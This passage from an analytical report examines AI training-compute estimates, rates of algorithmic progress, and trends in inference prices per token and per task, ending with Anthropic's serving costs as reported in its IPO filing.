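| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
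|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (reported hours) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash (estimate) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro (estimate) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base version still beat the base version of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks.

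The estimates don't cover later training, which probably matters much more for V4 than it did for V3. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, used RL on each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. V3's 5,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to what this stage cost for V4.

In the V4 report, DeepSeek instead emphasises how much compute and memory the models need to run. It estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text that V3.2 needs. Outsiders can test these figures because DeepSeek has released both models.

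## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Whether DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap for its time depends on how quickly the whole industry was learning to train models with less compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress* and express it as a yearly factor. The name is a little misleading, because most estimates also count gains from better training data. If the factor is g, a result that once took C₀ FLOP takes this much after t years:

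compute needed = C₀ / g^t

If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. The main estimates of this yearly factor range from about 3 to 60. At 60, the same result would take about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP after two years. The costs below assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after two years | Rental cost | Time for the compute to halve |
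|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²³ | $390,000 | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²² | $55,000 | 3.0 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $3,900 | 2.0 months |

At a factor of 3, a start-up could afford to repeat the result after two years. At 60, a hobbyist could.

### Estimates from losses and test scores

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training data and perplexities on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the loss also shrinks with time:

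L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

- t is the number of years since a reference date. N, D and their constants are as in the original formula.
- a sets how fast better methods reduce the loss from limited size.
- b does the same for the loss from limited data.

The formula has no floor because the data could not establish one. In this formula, one year of progress lowers the loss by as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the data by e^(b/β). Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so multiplying these two factors gives the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. By this estimate, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or factors of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval with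 updated data, from 1.5 to 64 a year.

The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this biases the result if developers with better methods tend to use more or less compute than others. Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate. The estimate covers only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead, combined into a single scale by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that:

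capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The team measured k on families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes, and found an average of 0.168. Among models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

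That result depends on just 12 models, four each from Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The factors for the three families are 5, 4 and 20, respectively, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The factor rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models.

The two estimates don't really contradict each other, because one measures how well models predicted text up to 2023 and the other test scores, which also improve with training after pretraining.

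### Catching up with a known result

*Frontier* progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. *Catch-up* is how fast the compute needed for a result falls after someone first achieves it. Catch-up is easier to measure. It should also be faster, because followers know the result is possible and can often train on the leader's output.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured catch-up for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through their compute on a logarithmic scale. The slopes vary wildly, as these examples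 from his results show:

| Score level | Models on the line | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 |

The median over all levels is 16. Scher's average on the logarithmic scale, using weights he chose by judgment, is 57, which he rounds to 60. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

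Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments. He argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe needed so much compute because their methods were poor. A line that starts from an inefficient model falls steeply as soon as an ordinary one appears. Scher removed both models and got an average of 44 and the same median of 16. Shah then agreed that his claim about the two models was wrong. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up, but he also thought 3 was too low.

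His general point holds up better than his specific claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by outside estimates, but nobody developed a tenfold improvement in that week. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B about five months later with an eleventh of the compute, an efficiency gain of over 300-fold a year, though mixture-of-experts designs like DeepSeek's already existed when Meta trained Llama. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of about 240 million-fold (5¹²) if repeated every month for a year.

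Missing data can exaggerate the slopes too. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no good compute estimate for it. The median, 16, is more trustworthy than the 60 in his title, because a few extreme slopes barely affect it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

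The researchers began with *ablation* experiments on a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions. Even after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the researchers could explain only a factor of about 76.

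They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. To reach an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the newer design's loss falls more steeply with compute. If excess loss falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, the saving grows with the new design's compute:

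saving at C = saving at C₀ × (C / C₀)^(q/p − 1)

If q is 1.25 times p, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. An eightfold saving at 10¹⁷ FLOP therefore becomes about 140-fold at 10²² FLOP.

Extending the measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
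- The move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributed 3.7.
- Everything else contributed about 2.6.

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains at larger scales. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, among other things.

The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, the team's scaling runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 2023 figures are for at least 10,000 times that much compute. The two changes would still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in slopes were off by 25%. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap between the two.

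Measured progress also depends on what a new model is compared with. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way, improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A developer could therefore report rapid yearly progress without having invented anything new.

### What this means for small developers and small tests

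Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better methods than small developers have. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected over ten years under Moore's law.

But one H100 at 40% utilisation can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds, and the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which the team finds the 3,360-fold gain would cost about $18,000 today. A small company can therefore get most of the gains the team describes. The disadvantage falls mainly on academic researchers who work with very small models, and on small companies if newer methods yield gains only at 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

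A compute saving measured on a small model may not apply to a large one. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Other methods work well only at large scale, so a developer with little compute may discard them. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

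A claim that a new method saves compute is much stronger if the developer measured the saving at several scales, because a single measurement can't show whether the saving shrinks as compute grows. For example, if a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP but only 1.2 at 10²¹, the saving may disappear well before 10²⁵.

### How companies probably measure their progress

Developers have the data to measure their own progress much better than outsiders can. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Tom Davidson suggested how they probably measure it. He is interested in whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress dramatically without more hardware, so he needs to know how much methods improve when compute stays the same.

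He illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. It therefore reports an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, Davidson would have the company train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then ask how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

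Davidson thinks the difference is usually small because companies probably compare methods that are only months apart, during which compute doesn't grow much, though he says he is guessing about how companies measure. That is reasonable for a single year, but errors compound. Over five years, a factor of 3.3 a year comes to about 410 and a factor of 2.5 to about 98. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, saying that past rates may be a poor guide to future ones because scale-dependent algorithms probably account for most of the past improvement in pretraining loss.

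For the second calculation, he asks companies to publish the performance of their new methods at the old level of compute and the scaling curve for the old methods. They could do this without revealing how the methods work. They could also hide the actual amounts of compute, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 report, because the calculation needs only ratios.

### Better data, distillation and tuning to tests

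Better data may have reduced the compute needed more than better model designs have. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

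Using both together gave a saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give. Patel and Han also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well. They think much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible, which tests on small models can't measure.

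Savings from better data are real if the model gets better at the work people want it to do, but they are less impressive if developers choose data that resembles the tests. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. He thinks Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3. Tests don't cover that knowledge, so Qwen3's focus on tested skills looks like a pure gain in efficiency.

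Distillation can produce even larger apparent savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a 33-fold saving, but a developer starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using about 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation helps a developer that has access to a stronger model, so it belongs in an estimate of catch-up. It does much less for the developer with the strongest model, which has no better model to distill. That is why *Rosetta Stone* tried to exclude distilled models and Scher kept them in. Both choices are hard to carry out because developers often don't say whether they distilled a model.

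Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they reduce training compute partly by using more inference compute. Scher checked his estimate against two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But it also wrote far longer answers and cost more to run, although it was smaller. The two base models, which had no reasoning training, scored about the same, so a good part of the reduction in training compute was real. Some of that reduction may have come from using older Qwen models to help generate the newer one's training text.

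### Developers' stated rates

The developers' figures below look modest beside some of the independent ones:

| Source | Yearly factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | About 4 | A guess at the overall rate |
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3 | Training after pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
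| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Test scores, mostly pretraining |
| Scher | 16 to 60 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Inventions they could identify, up to 2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small models, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | Best guess, including later training |

The agreement between the estimates of 3 and 4 offers only limited reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that sources with similar rates give quite different accounts of what improved. Anthropic calls its figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. If pretraining and later training each improved threefold a year and the gains multiplied, the overall rate would be 9, close to Epoch AI's best guess. But in the experiments above, the combined savings were usually smaller than the product of the individual savings.

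The range of independent estimates is too wide to refute any of the developers' figures, and a claimed factor of 2 or 40 a year would fit it almost as well. Epoch AI offers a simple check based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. The comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. That supports claims of several-fold yearly gains, although developers have had years to prepare for MMLU.

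Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies. That rate would also fit the range, but no company has published measurements to support it. OpenAI has said publicly that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls 40-fold a year, but that fall also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

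## Inference prices per token and per task

Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run, and developers pass part of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Developers charge by the token, but customers want finished work, which gets cheaper only if the model doesn't use enough extra tokens to cancel the lower price per token.

### From a token price to a task price

price per task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

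Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each success. The formula assumes that the customer notices every failure at no cost and tries again with the same chance of success.

In this invented example, a newer model charges a third less per token than an older one but reasons for three times as long:

| | Older model | Newer model |
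|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $15 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Price per attempt | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Routine task: success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Routine task: price per success | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| Hard task: success rate | 5% | 60% |
| Hard task: price per success | $6.00 | $1.00 |

The routine task costs 25% more with the newer model and the hard task costs 83% less, so a critic could truthfully quote the first figure and a seller the second. If a person also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost of the routine task falls from $10.60 to $7.00, because the newer model needs fewer checks.

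The average price paid per token can also rise because customers switch to better models. Suppose everyone uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens. A year later an equally good model costs $1, but 80% of usage has moved to a new flagship at $15. The average price is then 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1 = $12.20 per million tokens, even though the original level of quality costs a tenth of what it did.

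Bills include several token prices. Output costs more than input, and developers charge least for *cache reads*, which are input that the system has already processed and stored. Cache reads matter for agents because agents send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step.

### What happened when developers replaced their models

The testing company Artificial Analysis records what it would pay at list prices to run each model through its Intelligence Index. Its cost per task includes input, cached text, reasoning and answers, while the calculated figures in the table cover only output tokens.

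| Replacement | Price per token | Tokens used | Cost of the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | −67% | +60% | −47% (calculated) |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +100% | −40% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | No change | +40% | +91% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort | −20% | +63% | +30% (calculated) |

The price per token and the cost of the work moved in the same direction in only two of the four cases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5's token price doubled but its answers used 40% fewer tokens, so the cost rose by only 20%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports a price cut large enough to outweigh longer answers, so the cost fell.

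Sonnet 5's 40% increase in output can't by itself account for the 91% increase in its cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model also took about three times as many steps as Sonnet 4.6 in tests of agents. Each step sends the earlier text through the model again, so the input cost grows even if the model writes little. At regular prices, the average cost per task rose from about $1.20 to $2.29, which was more than for Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 has a higher price per token. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a third off and still listed that price in late September. At that price, a task costs about $1.53, still 27% more than with Sonnet 4.6.

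The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* treats this as a concealed price rise. That is only partly fair, because Sonnet 5 scored six points higher on the index, and customers who don't need the improvement can choose a lower effort setting, which makes the model reason less. With Opus 4.7, however, part of the increase applied at every effort setting, because Anthropic kept the price per token but introduced a tokenizer that splits the same text into about 30% more tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* puts the increase in cost per task at 30% to 40%. Outsiders can't directly compare prices per token across a change of tokenizer, because a token no longer covers the same amount of text.

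### Prices for a fixed level of performance

Researchers usually hold performance constant when they measure whether AI is getting cheaper. They choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

An early Epoch AI study used six benchmarks and about three years of prices per token. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all score levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch noted that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last.

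Prices per token can exaggerate the saving per task, because some cheap models match an older model's score by reasoning for longer. If a new model's price per token is 40 times lower but it uses eight times as many tokens, the task is only five times cheaper.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, using price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. They found that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the benchmarks on the newest leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year over the same period.

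The team also estimated how much of the decline came from technical progress. It used open-weight models because any hosting company can offer them, so competition should keep profit margins thin. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the results for GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. Hardware became about 1.3 times cheaper a year for the same performance, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, for a combined factor of about 4.2. If the full decline is 5-fold to 10-fold, something else contributed a further factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4, and lower profit margins are a likely candidate. This split is uncertain because the interval for algorithms is wide.

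### Epoch's report on the price of thought

In autumn 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which also counts the tokens each model uses. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079).

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for guessing, equivalent to 81.25% of answers correct. Reaching that score cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold reduction.

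The decline in price slows sharply over time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a new level and by 32% a quarter two years later. That is about a 75-fold drop per year at first and less than a 5-fold drop later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins and shows little about the cost of running the model.

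The method also assumes that customers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Few do, so most save less than the method estimates. A developer can also train a small model to do well on the tests, which makes it look like a better cheap substitute than it is. The five benchmarks also leave out long office and coding tasks, where agents' token use has grown a lot, so the price of answering a multiple-choice science question is a poor guide to the price of a week's programming.

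Epoch's most quoted comparison is that AI prices fell four times as fast as DNA sequencing prices. DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper a year and AI 13 times cheaper, a sevenfold difference. The figure of four is the ratio of their logarithms, ln 13 / ln 1.84 ≈ 4.2, which is a reasonable way to compare compound rates. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the AI series only begins in 2023 and that Epoch extrapolated the earlier part of its chart. The DNA data cover more than 20 years, so the AI rate has had much less time to slow down.

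*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an economic study, adjusts for quality using *hedonic regression*, a method that statistical agencies apply to products such as computers. It estimates how much of a price reflects measured quality, then tracks the price with quality held constant. To calculate the price per task, the study multiplies each model's list price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests.

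That index rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. If these are logarithmic units, as is usual with this method, the true annual change could be anything from a 46% fall to a fourfold rise. All 12 of the study's intervals for prices per task include zero, so it doesn't prove that completing a task is getting more expensive or cheaper.

The study's weak point is its token counts, because for 66% of the observations it had to use a count measured later than the month it was applied to. Its data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in research on the price of thought, so they can't be used to test the steep decline that Epoch found.

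### Altman's tenfold claim

In February 2025, Altman said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That claim can be checked directly against the studies above and a figure from Stanford's AI Index. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports the index's finding that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is more than 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

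| What stays constant | What the price covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's level, 2022–2024 | Tokens | 19-fold |
| GPT-4's level in science | Tokens | 40-fold |
| Various scores on six benchmarks | Tokens | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Various scores, MIT FutureTech | Benchmark runs | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Various scores on games, Epoch 2026 | Test questions | 7-fold to 9-fold |
| Various scores in mathematics, Epoch 2026 | Test questions | 16-fold to 19-fold |
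| A level that a model has just reached, Epoch 2026 | Test questions | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later, Epoch 2026 | Test questions | 5-fold |

Altman's figure is a fair average for a customer whose needs stay the same and who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model. It is far too low for the months after a new level of ability appears, and about twice as high as it should be for abilities that are two years old. Most of the price data available when he spoke showed faster declines, so he wasn't choosing the most flattering number.

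The claimed decline doesn't apply to customers who always buy the newest model in a developer's main line. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and $20 for Opus 5.5 in September 2026, a fall of 20% in ten months. This doesn't contradict Altman's claim, because those customers were buying a better model each time. But anyone who uses his figure to forecast a company's AI bill will badly underestimate it if the company keeps upgrading.

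### Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that input and output prices fell by 20% and attributes the rest of the saving to lower token use. On those figures, the model would need 25% fewer tokens, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

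That calculation leaves out the cache. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. If c is the share of an Opus 5 bill that pays for cache reads, the price changes alone reduce the bill by:

saving = 20% + 40% × c

The value of c depends on the work. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, reports Anthropic's statement that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a lower share, based on independent measurements of coding agents on five software tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Cache reads were 90% of tokens but 27% of the cost at low effort, and 94% of tokens but 38% of the cost at maximum effort.

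Those shares should be fairly similar for Opus 5. The study's figures imply that Kimi K3's cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input and its output five times as much, and Opus 5 had the same ratios. But Opus models may use tokens in different proportions, and the breakdown leaves out the extra charge for storing text in the cache.

| Share of the old bill for cache reads | Saving from prices alone | Cut in tokens needed to reach 40% |
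|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 27% | 31% | 13% |
| 38% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 40% | None |

For coding agents, then, Opus 5.5 probably needs to use only about 10% fewer tokens to meet the claim, a much smaller reduction than the headline prices imply. If cache reads make up most of the bill, any reduction in tokens would take the saving above 40%. Anthropic's two statements are most consistent if its typical workloads also include tasks that use the cache less, such as short conversations.

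Anthropic's figure applies at default settings, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that Anthropic lowered the default effort from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5. Some of the reduction in tokens therefore probably comes from the lower setting. Customers still save money if the results are as good, but they could have saved some of it by setting Opus 5 to medium.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, whether Opus 5.5 cost less than Opus 5 depended on the effort setting. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost, according to Digital Matters. At maximum effort, it wrote about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a cost of $5.98 per task and $8,708 for the whole index at this setting. Output accounts for about 60% of the index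 total, since 260 million tokens at $20 per million come to $5,200.

The same model costs more than four times as much at one setting as at another. The claimed 40% lies between the two independent results, so it is plausible, but neither test compares the two models at their defaults. To confirm the claim, someone would have to run Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium on the same tasks. Comparing the new cost with the figures Artificial Analysis published for Opus 5 in July wouldn't work, because the company has since changed the tests in its index.

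### Whether new abilities stay expensive

Ord sees the cost that longer reasoning adds to every answer as a lasting economic burden, while Epoch AI replies that any particular ability soon gets cheaper. Both can be right, for example, if each year's new ability costs three times as much per task as the previous year's did when it was new, but the price of each ability falls tenfold a year after it appears. Threefold growth is the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues measured for leading models.

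| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability new in year 0 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Ability new in year 1 | | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| Ability new in year 2 | | | $9.00 | $0.90 |
| Ability new in year 3 | | | | $27.00 |

Each row supports Epoch's claim, since no ability stays expensive for long. But a customer who always wants the newest ability pays $1, $3, $9 and then $27 in successive years. Someone who waits a year for each one pays $0.10, $0.30 and $0.90, which is one-thirtieth of the newest ability's price at the time but still triples every year. Waiting saves a lot of money, but the cost of keeping up still grows as long as each new ability starts out more expensive than the last.

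Growth like that can't continue for long unless the work also becomes more valuable. If the cost per task tripled every year, it would rise from $5.98 today to about $1,450 in five years. Customers would pay that for a month of skilled work, but not for a slightly better answer to the same question.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in inference. If a model once did an hour of human work for $2 and now does ten hours' worth for $20, the price per task has risen tenfold, but the price per hour hasn't changed. Ord's concern applies to cases where a model spends more on a task of the same size.

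Outsiders can separate the two by giving old and new models identical tasks. The results so far are mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of reasoning budgets, newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, which supports Redwood's view. On the same index, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort both used far more tokens than their predecessors, which supports Ord's. However, Opus 5.5 could match its predecessor's best score with far fewer tokens.

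Epoch's answer also relies on prices continuing to fall, and a chip shortage could interrupt the decline for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that, on current trends, demand from agents working with long texts will soon exceed the supply of compute. Developers would then charge more for their best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Epoch thinks those smaller models will soon match today's best. Even on this forecast, customers who need the newest abilities would face the rising costs that worry Ord, at least until supply catches up.

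## What company accounts and energy reports show about serving costs

A falling price doesn't prove that a model has become cheaper to run. The two are linked by the seller's margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving the customer:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

If a task costs $3 to serve and the developer charges $20, the margin is 85%. The developer could cut the price by 40%, to $12, without saving anything on chips, and still have a 75% margin. A developer with a 12% margin would lose money on every task after the same cut. Anthropic's overall margin rose from about 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later, which gave it much more room to cut prices.

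Spare capacity and subsidies also affect prices. A developer that has already rented its chips pays for them even when they are idle, so serving one more customer costs it little beyond electricity, and it can make sense to charge less than the average cost. Investors can cover losses for years while a company builds its customer base. A chip shortage, by contrast, lets developers charge well above cost.

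### What Anthropic counts as the cost of serving customers

The best public evidence on these costs comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before its shares began trading publicly in November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The company is legally liable for what it states in the filing, though the 2026 figures are unaudited.

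Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the main figures:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue left after cost of revenue | 12% | 85% |
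| Largest possible share of compute spent on paying customers | 44% | 27% |

*Cost of revenue* is the accounting line for the cost of serving paying customers. For Anthropic, this is mainly the cost of running Claude for them. It excludes three other expenses that a critic could reasonably want to include.

Partner fees are the clearest case of a cost that grows with every sale, much as chip costs do, but is recorded outside the cost of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that businesses can buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and that the cloud company keeps a fee. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, more than the whole cost of revenue, but Anthropic records them under sales and marketing.

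Free use of Claude also takes compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that it cost at most $640 million in the half-year. Its upper limit for the first half of 2025, $119 million, almost equals Anthropic's entire sales and marketing expense for that period. Tom's Hardware therefore seems to treat free use as part of that expense, so adding the two would probably count free use twice.

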